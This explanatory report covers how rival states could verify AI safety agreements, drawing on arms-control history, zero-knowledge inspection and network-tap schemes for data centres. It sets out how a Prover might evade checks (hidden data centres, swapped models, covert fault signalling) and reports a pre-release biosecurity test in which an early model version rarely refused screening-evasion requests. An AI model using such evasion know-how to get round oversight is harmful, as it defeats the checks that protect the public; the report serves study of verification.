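# Verifying AI safety and security standards while protecting secrets

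## What must be checked and what must stay secret

In AI governance, verification means checking whether a company or state is keeping an agreed rule about how it builds, tests, uses or guards its AI systems. It matters most between rivals, since either may refuse to limit its own work if it cannot tell whether the other has accepted the same limit. It is also hardest between rivals, because much of what an inspector would want to examine in an AI company is worth stealing.

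One possible rule would let a company widely deploy a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day, only after testing how much the model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction and dealing with any serious risk the tests find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, uses a rule much like this one as an example. An agreement between governments on such a rule remains hypothetical. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported in September that the two countries had agreed to continue talks and had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. A state can send such an alert without proving anything about its models.

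Something close to the rule already happens inside companies. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside check of an OpenAI model for biological misuse. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The testers had several versions of the model, including one with all biological safeguards removed. They found that an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening when the separate filters around the model were switched off. After they reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test.

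A rival government reading this account would still need to find out whether the model the public now uses is the one OpenAI submitted for testing, and whether the testers reported the results accurately. It would also need to find out whether a developer in this position could be running a second, untested model in the same data centres, or in a data centre that nobody outside knows about.

The most direct way to check would be to give the rival access to the developer's systems, but no developer would agree to that. The developer would refuse to share the model's weights, because whoever copies them has the model. It would also withhold its training algorithms, which competitors could reuse, and its users' conversations, which it has promised to protect. A state would also want to keep secret its military and intelligence uses of AI and the weak points in its data centres' security. *AI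 Verification* (Harack, 2026) attributes this reluctance to states' fear that other states will exploit vulnerabilities in their industrial and military systems, and to companies' fear that competitors will learn the insights behind their advantage.

Verification has to protect the inspector's secrets as well as the developer's. As Harack points out, a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a developer who sees the questions in advance can train the model to pass the test.

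### The basic terms

The *Prover* is the state or company that must show it follows the rule, and the *Verifier* is the state, agency or auditor that checks. If an American agency examined a Chinese laboratory, the laboratory or the Chinese state would be the Prover. Under a treaty between equals, each state would be both Prover and Verifier.

*Weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that make up a trained AI model. *Training* is the computation that produces or changes those numbers, for instance by adjusting them over months to predict text better. *Inference* is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The distinction matters for the weapons rule because a little extra training after the tests can make a model stop refusing.

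A *hash commitment* is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file gives a different string, and nobody can rebuild the file from the string. On the day of the weapons tests, the developer could compute the string for its weights and give it to the Verifier. Months later, the two sides could repeat the calculation on the weights then in service, in a facility that both guard. A match means the weights have not changed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version for training, in which the developer saves and hashes snapshots of the weights so that a Verifier can later rerun part of the training and check whether one snapshot leads to the next. A commitment fixes what was in a file, but by itself it is no evidence that the file was the one in use.

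A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the Verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In principle, a developer could prove that the committed weights gave a certain answer to a certain question without revealing the weights. The obstacle is computing time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the time for existing cryptographic proofs at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters.

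*Confidential computing* means running code in a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot read. Both sides inspect the program, then each supplies encrypted data, and only the result comes out. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange, in which each party had data it did not want to reveal. Harack thinks the method is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not count on current versions to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

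### Rules, checks and penalties

Verification ends with a finding about compliance, and any response to that finding, such as sanctions or export controls, is enforcement. Baker and colleagues make this distinction and cite nuclear non-proliferation, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance and then refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. A chip built to block forbidden work would both demonstrate compliance and compel it, and whoever controlled the blocking would hold power over the other side's data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) instead separates an agreement's rules and institutions from the technical mechanisms that both verify and enforce compliance.

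Confirming that a developer followed a rule does not show that the rule is good. A Verifier can establish that a model scored below some mark on a test of weapons knowledge, but not that a score below the mark makes the model safe. For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. Anthropic defined these categories itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published the month before, lists a change to the threshold for novel weapons. A Verifier could confirm compliance with the old threshold or the new one without learning which protects people better.

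With that question set aside, many kinds of rules can be checked in the same way. The table gives examples from Baker and colleagues, who describe how each could become a rule about models, data and code.

| Purpose | Example of a rule | What the Verifier would look at |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: evaluations | Test frontier models regularly for risks to international security | Models and their outputs, at set intervals of training computation or performance |
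| Safety: mitigations | Reduce known risks during development or deployment | Training data and code; filters on what goes into a model and checks on what comes out |
| Safety: halts | Stop developing or widely deploying a model while its risks are unmanageable | Signs of a stronger successor with a suspect training history, or of new outputs from the halted model |
| Transparency | Disclose all frontier models, their training computation or their test results | Model design and training data, from which the amount of computation follows |
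| Benefit-sharing | Give other countries access to one's best model | Whether the outputs come from the promised model, and whether it outperforms the developer's others |
| Arms control | Restrict frontier models specialised for military purposes | Use of weapons data in training |

The military row is the least certain, because a narrow military application may need only a small model, and small models are much harder to find. The other rules share most of their verification work, which is to establish which models, data and code the Prover used and then run the relevant tests on them.

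### Four subgoals

The framework in Baker and colleagues begins with declarations. Organisations that own or use large amounts of AI hardware report in confidence what they own and what they ran on it. A violator can then put something false or forbidden in the declaration, or leave something out. Each of those possibilities divides again, which gives four things for the Verifier to establish:

- 1A: the declared models and outputs came about in the way the Prover claims.
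- 1B: those models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires.
- 2A: the known data centres did no large-scale undeclared work.
- 2B: there are no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used for violations.

If all four hold, no large-scale use of AI chips can have broken the rule. In practice, each holds only with some probability, so the conclusion does too.

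In the weapons example, a developer that submits a safe model for testing and serves a different one to the public violates 1A. One that honestly declares a model that fails the tests but deploys it anyway violates 1B. Training a second model overnight on the same machines falls under 2A, and training it in an unreported building falls under 2B. The scheme grew out of the IAEA's practice of checking whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. Engineers have since adopted it, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) states its aims as subgoals 1A and 2A.

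A Prover who wants to cheat has to defeat only one of the four, and will choose the easiest. The chance that the whole regime catches a deliberate violation is therefore roughly the smallest of the four separate chances:

P(detection) ≈ min(p₁A, p₁B, p₂A, p₂B)

As an invented example, suppose a regime would catch 95% of false declarations, 90% of forbidden properties, 90% of undeclared work in known data centres and 20% of hidden data centres. A well-informed violator would build a hidden data centre and be caught about 20% of the time. Catching 99% of false declarations instead of 95% would not change that.

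Baker and colleagues acknowledge exceptions to the rule of thumb. Hiding a data centre may cost so much that a violator prefers a riskier but cheaper route. Small violations under several subgoals can also add up to a large one, so they suggest a safety margin, such as setting each subgoal's threshold at half the overall threshold.

Not every rule needs all four. A cap on how many AI chips a country may own requires only 2B, because what the chips do doesn't matter. A promise to serve customers a particular model requires only 1A. The weapons rule is more demanding because the Prover must show that *no* untested model is in wide use, and showing that it has not done something depends on its declarations being complete.

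### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to meet the four subgoals. Each layer is a group of similar methods that, if fully built, could meet all four on its own.

| Layer | Source of the evidence | Coverage of the subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Security functions inside the AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran (1A, 1B, 2A); chips that refuse forbidden work (2B) |
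| Network taps | Devices that log data passing between chips | Comparison of traffic with declarations (1A, 2A); tests on separate trusted chips (1B); tracking of chips, or sealed servers that refuse forbidden work (2B) |
| Analogue sensors | Instruments that measure physical traces such as power use | Repetition of sampled work (1A); tests on separate trusted chips (1B); accounting for the total computation (2A); tracking of chips, or sealed servers (2B) |
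| Whistleblowers | Staff who report a violation on purpose | All four |
| Interviews | Staff who reveal a violation under questioning | All four |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | All four |

Adding layers helps more than strengthening an already strong subgoal. If two independent methods each miss a certain violation half the time, together they miss it a quarter of the time. This calculation assumes full independence, and Baker and colleagues call their layers only *largely* independent. For instance, taps and sensors both rely on trusted chips for testing, so a flaw in those chips would weaken both. But the human layers can protect the technical ones, because tampering with a chip or a sensor requires people, who may reveal it.

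Satellite images, financial audits and public information appear in the paper only as supplements. A capable state could get around each of them, though one of the main layers might detect the attempt.

### What the framework leaves out

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and held 18 semi-structured interviews with experts in fields including computer security, hardware, machine learning and AI policy. For each method, they looked for ways to defeat it and then for ways to repair it, and they kept as main methods those that at least plausibly met their criteria. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but they did not test any of them and leave the engineering to others.

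Their framework covers only what thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months, because a lower limit would be impractical to enforce. By their arithmetic, 100 high-end gaming cards match the computing power of 33 Nvidia H100s, an AI chip of the same generation, so a Verifier who wanted to police tens of AI chips would have to make sure that nobody anywhere was assembling 100 gaming cards. Smaller operations can therefore escape. The researchers concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even without large-scale deployment. That gap is awkward for a rule about weapons, where a small group with a copy of the weights might be the worst case. The framework also mostly leaves out the general cybersecurity of AI companies, which directly affects whether such a group could get its copy.

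Any fixed threshold also loses its meaning over time, because chips and algorithms improve and a given level of capability needs less hardware each year. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification cannot prevent a given capability indefinitely. It can be used to monitor the frontier while others prepare defences.

They conclude that a Prover could probably get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. The human layers could start sooner, but their reliability is uncertain. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, reached a compatible view using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. More than a year later, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification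 of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, still described the mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing.

### Kinds of evidence

The history of arms control is the main evidence of how rival states behave when real secrets are at stake. It can show which inspections governments have tolerated and which caught cheating. The analogy to AI is imperfect because an inspector can count missiles, but counting computers doesn't reveal what they are running, since identical machines can run very different computations.

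Engineering designs show what would follow if certain conditions held. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a scheme in which the Verifier captures, hashes and timestamps all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, and the Prover must later show that its declared work matches the record. A match is reliable evidence about the Prover's work only if the record covers all the traffic.

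Laboratory tests can quantify such conditions, but each test relies on its own assumptions. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a study of what a Verifier can infer from a data centre's electricity use, assumes that the Prover controls nearly everything except the meter. It also assumes that the declared computation ran, since a power meter alone cannot confirm this. Its results therefore apply to undeclared work (subgoal 2A) and depend on subgoal 1A already being met.

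Human sources can help with any of the subgoals, including detecting hidden data centres, where no sensors will be installed. A credible insider with documents may be enough to establish a violation. A lack of such reports is much weaker evidence of compliance, because a state may have confined a violation to a few people it vets and watches.

Outside checks at AI companies come closest to how the weapons rule would operate, because they involve real models, working testers and consequences before release. SecureBio found a fault and OpenAI changed the model. But the testers examined the versions that OpenAI gave them, so their report is evidence about the properties of a declared model (subgoal 1B), and a rival government could not use it to learn what else the company's data centres were running.

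## What arms control shows about inspection and secrecy

To learn what else an AI company was running, a rival government would need far more access than SecureBio had. States have long fought over access when negotiating about weapons. Two rivals who both limit their weapons can keep the same balance of power and save money, yet Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that they seldom agree to do so. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. A state can remove that fear by letting inspectors see enough of its territory, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states hold back because the inspectors would also learn things that help their own side in a war or an arms race.

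### When no level of access will do

Their model has two players. The Prover could arm in secret. The Verifier can respond with war, sanctions or more weapons of its own, all of which are costly. Under a deal, the Prover stays unarmed and the Verifier gives it better terms in return. Leaving out the model's discount on future gains, the Prover has no reason to cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

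The right side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, the Prover is better off by G than if the Verifier had caught and punished it. The left side is what the Prover puts at risk. S is the total value the deal saves for the Prover and the Verifier, so it is the most the Verifier can offer as a reward. The Prover loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the attempt fails and monitoring detects it, which happens with probability τ.

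Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ = 0.1, S = 20, k = 1 and G = 100. The right side is 9, and the left side reaches 9 when τ is about 0.39, so monitoring that detects about 39% of attempts is enough. If the new weapons are worth twice as much (G = 200), monitoring has to detect 94% of them.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, because inspectors who visit bases and factories may learn where the Prover is weak. Past some level of access, the Verifier would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. The Prover can foresee this and will refuse to allow that much access. Suppose this point comes when the Verifier has enough access to detect 70% of attempts. With G = 100, the two sides can agree on any detection rate between 39% and 70%. With G = 200, no level of access satisfies both requirements,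 so there is no deal, even though both sides would benefit from one.

The minimum rises when the forbidden thing is small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, and the maximum falls when other secrets are in the same buildings. In the model, if inspection exposed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the Prover could allow more inspection until cheating was no longer worthwhile. This is the theoretical case for inspection methods that reveal less.

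States can also avoid the problem by limiting only what they can watch from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers capped the number and size of large warships without inspections, since spies and newspapers were almost certain to notice a battleship under construction. They made no such deal on aircraft or armies. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". According to researchers at Uppsala University (2026), nearly 40% of agreements have no oversight.

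By 1996, five years after the Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to fear that inspections would endanger Saddam Hussein's life. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials mistook the obstruction for a sign of hidden weapons. An AI company or a state might likewise turn inspectors away even if it has nothing forbidden to hide.

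Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the conflict was in each case mainly from what officials said and wrote at the time. These statements are good evidence that officials worried about exposure, but weaker evidence that the worry decided the outcome. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that leadership changes and unrest can lead rivals to accept intensive verification they had avoided.

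### What inspectors saw and what states hid

In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, the United States asked to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union because seismometers could not always distinguish earthquakes from underground nuclear explosions. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and often said that more would amount to spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account. The Americans lowered their demand to ten and then seven, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported at the time. The dispute was partly a misunderstanding. After two informal conversations without an interpreter, Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean would accept two to four inspections, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

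The two sides exchanged technical information in ten private meetings in January 1963. The Office of the Historian's *258. Editorial Note* reports that the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 permanent seismic stations, and that both sides supplied figures for background noise at possible sites for automatic stations. They still disagreed, and in July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of three inspections. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground.

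Mark Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, opens his essay on AI, *Proving the Negative* (2026), with this episode. He writes that three and seven were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' figures. The case also supports Coe and Vaynman, though imperfectly, because fear of spying was probably not the only obstacle. The American military had wanted to go on testing, and the United States was preparing new underground tests within weeks of signing.

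Two decades later, the superpowers did agree to intrusive inspections, in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). Satellites could not reliably track the mobile missiles it covered. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" but then concluded that it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial processes. The final treaty allowed close inspection but narrowed the access. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, the banned Soviet SS-20 missile had the same first stage as the permitted SS-25. The United States used a sensor at a missile factory to detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of the others. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspections ended in 2001, as the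 treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

The START treaties on long-range weapons also limited what inspectors could see. Under New START, the last of them, inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year, and at missile bases they counted the warheads on a chosen missile. The Prover could cover the warheads first to hide their design. Counting was enough because the treaty limited deployed weapons, which sit on missiles, submarines and bombers that are easy to count. These methods worked for years, but they could not stop Russia from suspending its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023 (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Rakotoarimanga's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (2026)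 describes this as the end of the last binding transparency framework for US and Russian strategic nuclear forces.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most far-reaching inspection rules on paper. Besides routine visits to declared sites, any member may demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The inspected state may, however, limit what inspectors see, under rules called *managed access*. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain the chemicals listed in the treaty. It may also have inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random or, in exceptional cases, admit only certain inspectors to part of the site. If the state holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means.

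These rules would be easy to apply in a data centre, where the Prover could cover screens and let the Verifier choose server racks at random. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Routine inspections have a much better record, and by 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. However, Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. The convention is strong evidence that states will admit inspectors to declared sites, but little evidence of how well managed access would work if a Prover were trying to hide a violation.

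In nuclear safeguards, states declare their nuclear material to a third party, the IAEA, which keeps the declarations confidential (Krawec, 2026). The declarations itemise the material at each facility by type, quantity, form and location, and inspectors compare them with their own measurements to see whether any is missing. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* describes how the agency also checks declarations against trade data, news and scientific papers. It proposes an AI equivalent, a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre, but rates its feasibility as low because no institution has the authority to require one.

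A trusted third party can in principle avoid the dilemma by seeing everything and reporting only whether the Prover complied. Coe and Vaynman say this works only if both sides think the third party is impartial and secure against spies, and Iraq doubted this. IAEA safeguards in Iraq during the 1980s also covered only declared nuclear material, and inspectors missed a secret weapons programme. States then gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared work. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran suggests that states are least willing to open military sites. Coe and Vaynman point out that it provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, since visits there might have helped the United States choose targets.

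Biological weapons are the clearest failure. The 1972 convention that bans them has no standing inspection system. From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol with declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, saying it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the draft gave inspectors too little access to verify compliance but enough to endanger secrets. A government that disliked the protocol for other reasons might have said the same, and Daley lists disputes over biodefence and export controls among the causes. He also draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) to explain why the technology made the politics harder. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full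 of trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

### Machines that give only a verdict

Under New START, inspectors only had to count warheads, so covers could hide a warhead's design. If a future treaty limited warheads in storage, or required states to dismantle them, inspectors would have to confirm that an object in a container was a real warhead. Measuring its radiation would show whether it was real, but would also reveal the design.

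One solution is an *information barrier*, in which an instrument measures the object, a computer inside the instrument analyses the data, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. The computer can test for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare the measurement with a template, which is a measurement of a known warhead. Attributes are easier to agree on than templates but also easier to cheat, because the Prover knows which thresholds a fake must meet. The Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, between Russia, the United States and the IAEA, used attributes. It confirmed only that plutonium was present, that its mass met a minimum, and that its isotopic composition was within set limits.

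Two adversaries must trust the same computer. The Prover has to be sure that it does not leak secrets, and the Verifier has to be sure that its green light is accurate, even though the instrument probably stays with the Prover between inspections. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes how an inspector could steal the data, or the weapon's owner could tamper with the device so that a harmless object passes as a warhead.

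*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposed an inspection that never records the secret. A developed version appeared in *Nature* in 2014. The inspection fires neutrons through the object at an array of detectors that each keep a running count. Dense material blocks more neutrons, so the pattern of counts is a picture of the object's inside. Before the inspection, the Prover secretly loads each detector with a count equal to the number of neutrons that a genuine warhead would block there. If an unobstructed detector would count 1,200, and the warhead lets through 500 at that position, the Prover loads 700.

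The table works this through for three detectors, with invented numbers.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret preload | 700 | 400 | 550 |
| Added by a genuine warhead | 500 | 800 | 650 |
| **Total the inspector sees** | **1,200** | **1,200** | **1,200** |
| Added by a fake with material missing | 500 | 1,000 | 650 |
| **Total the inspector sees** | **1,200** | **1,400** | **1,200** |

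The genuine warhead gives a flat reading that the inspector could have predicted, so the inspector learns only that the object matches. Real counts vary at random, typically by about √1,200, or 35, so a gap of 200 is far too large to be chance. The random variation is the same whatever the warhead looks like, so it also reveals nothing about the design.

A dishonest Prover could load the detectors to match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspection includes a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and the inspector randomly assigns a set of detectors to each object. With one reference and one fake, the Prover has to prepare a different set for each, and the inspector's random assignment mismatches them half the time. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. For n objects, if a mismatch passes unnoticed with probability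 β, a cheating Prover's chance of escaping detection in one round is at most 1/n + β(1 − 1/n). With ten objects and β = 0.1, that is 19%.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the idea physically in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. They built stand-ins for warheads from two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood. The seven detectors were tubes of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so they had no electronics to tamper with. The researchers preloaded the tubes and compared five objects, adding up ten exposures of each for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per tube. The valid object gave a flat reading within the expected noise. Three fakes, with the cubes swapped left to right or a steel cube added or removed, were detected beyond reasonable doubt. The fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was harder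 to detect, because a valid object would produce a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time. The researchers suggested repeated tests or a stricter criterion for such cases. The experiment supports the principle, but it used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it leaves open how well the method would catch a skilfully made fake warhead.

A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had already found weaknesses in the design. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015), Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues warned that the secret stays safe only when the test succeeds. In the example above, the reading of 1,400 reveals something about the preload, and if the neutron source never switched on, the inspector would see the entire preload. Misalignments too small to notice in one test could add up to a picture of the object over many tests. The method also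 proves only that objects are alike, so without a trusted reference, all of them could be equivalent to an empty container. *Nature*'s version suggests taking the reference from a deployed missile, but someone would then have to guard that reference between inspections. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), which tested another template method, leaves the authenticity of the template an open question.

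With hash commitments, AI inspectors would avoid measurement noise and misalignment, because two files are either identical or not. They would still face the reference problem, because a commitment alone does not show which model is in use.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that familiar verification problems interact in AI, so that solving one can worsen another. His test case is an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. A monitor checking the agreement might want data on chips, their use and network traffic, but the same data could reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power, or which sites do military work. Better AI tools would help the monitor find undeclared runs, but would also help it infer these secrets, including from records stored years earlier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*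 (2021) argues more generally that monitoring technology does not always ease arms control, because information that shows compliance can also give a military advantage.

In Daley's loop, fear of these inferences leads the Prover to restrict its data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which revives the original fear. Daley draws the role of domestic opponents from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The effect was real, but its usefulness for cheating depended on geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents assumed the conditions that made cheating easiest and treated any remaining possibility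 of cheating as a reason to reject a ban.

The cases support parts of this loop but don't show that it is inevitable. By 1963, according to the Crimson, advances in seismology had made the American demand for inspections look unwarranted, yet the demand remained, which fits Daley's view of politics. By contrast, Coe and Vaynman argue that the first round of strategic arms talks (SALT) succeeded where similar talks in 1964 had failed because better satellites let each side count missiles without entering the other's territory. INF is stronger evidence against inevitability, since its negotiators escaped something very like Daley's loop. They asked for less access and added a sensor with a narrow purpose, and both governments then judged the risk acceptable. However, Soviet leaders had also stopped believing their own military's objections, so the sensor doesn't fully explain the outcome.

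Verdict-only designs limit the intelligence that an inspection can yield by giving the Verifier only a yes-or-no answer. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so twelve monthly answers carry at most twelve bits, and no future AI can extract more from the answers themselves. This partly answers Daley's second warning, but information can still leak from the circumstances of the tests. Their dates may reveal when a company finishes its models, and an adversary can combine them with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. A red light also doesn't show whether there was a violation or a fault. To find out, the Verifier would have to ask for more access when the Prover had most reason to refuse.

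Daley accepts that a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what an inspection reveals. He wants designers to go further and make whole monitoring systems *filterable*, meaning that the Prover can check what the Verifier collected, kept and passed on. He cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but regards filterability against a hostile state as conjecture. He also proposes that experts from both sides test methods together before negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists spent two decades doing this for nuclear tests, working on ideas that the 1996 test-ban treaty later used, but AI would need much shorter cycles.

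### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

INF inspectors could watch a missile being crushed and know that it was gone. Software is easy to copy, so a developer can delete a model in front of witnesses and keep a copy elsewhere, and no inspection of the first machine will find it. Late detection is therefore less useful than it was for missiles or battleships, which took years to build and deploy in numbers. Daley notes that a regime that discovers a forbidden training run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He wants checks during training and a fast procedure for challenges. Copying is less of a problem for rules about what a developer does with a declared model, because the evidence comes from the model's continuing use.

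Computing is also more dual-use than missiles ever were. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that counting and capping work for a class of weapons but not for a general-purpose capability such as AI. The failure to limit aircraft between the wars supports this view. But a large training cluster is easier to find than a fermenter, since it needs thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of power. Inspecting the cluster is harder, because the same machines may serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, that raises the minimum access inspectors need and lowers the maximum the inspected side can safely allow. A rule that only counts chips avoids some of this difficulty.

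Finally, an AI lead might last. Many nuclear agreements rested on rough parity, with each side able to destroy the other even if the other cheated. If the first state to build a sufficiently advanced AI could stay ahead for good, the gain from cheating, G in the model, would be far larger. Doubling G in the example above raised the necessary detection rate from 39% to 94%. The leader would also have less reason to sign an agreement, since even a duty to give warning would help its rival catch up. Daley therefore limits his proposal to a world in which neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. No inspection method can determine whether that condition holds in 2026, because it depends on AI itself and on what governments believe.

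## Checking a data centre from outside the chips

To check declared work, the Verifier needs a record of it that the Prover cannot alter later and that reveals none of the Prover's secrets. Engineers hope to get such a record from the cables that connect the chips to the outside world. A secure facility would then repeat a random sample of the recorded work and compare the results.

Checking compliance with an AI agreement by rerunning samples of training goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In Shavit's scheme, the AI chips themselves would occasionally save the snapshots of weights that a Verifier needs for the reruns, and the developer would keep records of the training in between. Shavit also proposed tracking chips through the supply chain, so that nobody could assemble a large cluster outside the system.

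The Verifier has to trust the chips because they take the snapshots. Baker and colleagues proposed keeping the reruns but collecting the evidence with network taps or analogue sensors. They think this may be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable. The reruns would take place in "trusted clusters", small computing facilities that both sides can physically secure. Harack and colleagues also proposed a mutually verified data centre, along with "digital perimeters" that commit the Prover to a record of the traffic crossing a cluster's boundary.

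*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines these parts into one system. It assumes the worst case, in which the Prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies to break the rules and the Verifier is a similar alliance trying to steal the Prover's secrets.

### From a question to a verdict

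Suppose a developer has promised to serve the public only one tested model, and a user asks its chatbot a question. The Prover has already given the Verifier a hash of the approved model. It also declares its work in a manifest, which identifies the item in each stretch of network traffic, such as the answer to a particular request. The Verifier learns what kind of work the Prover claims to have done and when, but not what anyone asked. These claims are unverified until the later steps test them.

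The question and the answer both pass through a network tap. The tap hashes the data in groups of packets, the small units networks use to carry data, without separating one user's conversation from another's. The Verifier receives only the hashes, though their number may show roughly how busy the cluster is. The Prover receives an identical copy of the hashes and recomputes them from its own record of the traffic, so it can confirm that the tap sent nothing else.

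The Prover then stores the original data. At any later time, the Verifier can pick some hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The Prover learns which records the Verifier wants to examine but cannot replace them, because different data would give different hashes.

A single hash can cover text from more than one conversation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token, which is a word or part of a word. If the first answer is 120 tokens long and the second is 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To meet a challenge to that hash, the Prover has to produce both questions and both answers.

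These data go into the verification cluster, which Cankaya would put inside the Prover's site so that the secrets never leave, even in encrypted form. Each side has its own computer there, which reassembles the traffic, checks it against the hash and reruns the question through the declared model to see whether the answer is the same. It then applies the agreed rule, such as checking that the model is on an approved list. The Verifier's computer therefore handles the Prover's secrets, but it can send anything out only through a channel that the Prover watches.

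A verdict leaves the cluster only if the two computers agree on it. Normally, the Verifier learns only that the chosen hashes passed. If some failed, the verdict could also identify the suspicious ones.

If the Prover can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different answer, the Prover may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the two computers disagree, there is no verdict and the two sides have to investigate. A malicious device could also send information to the Verifier, one bit at a time, by causing faults on purpose, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

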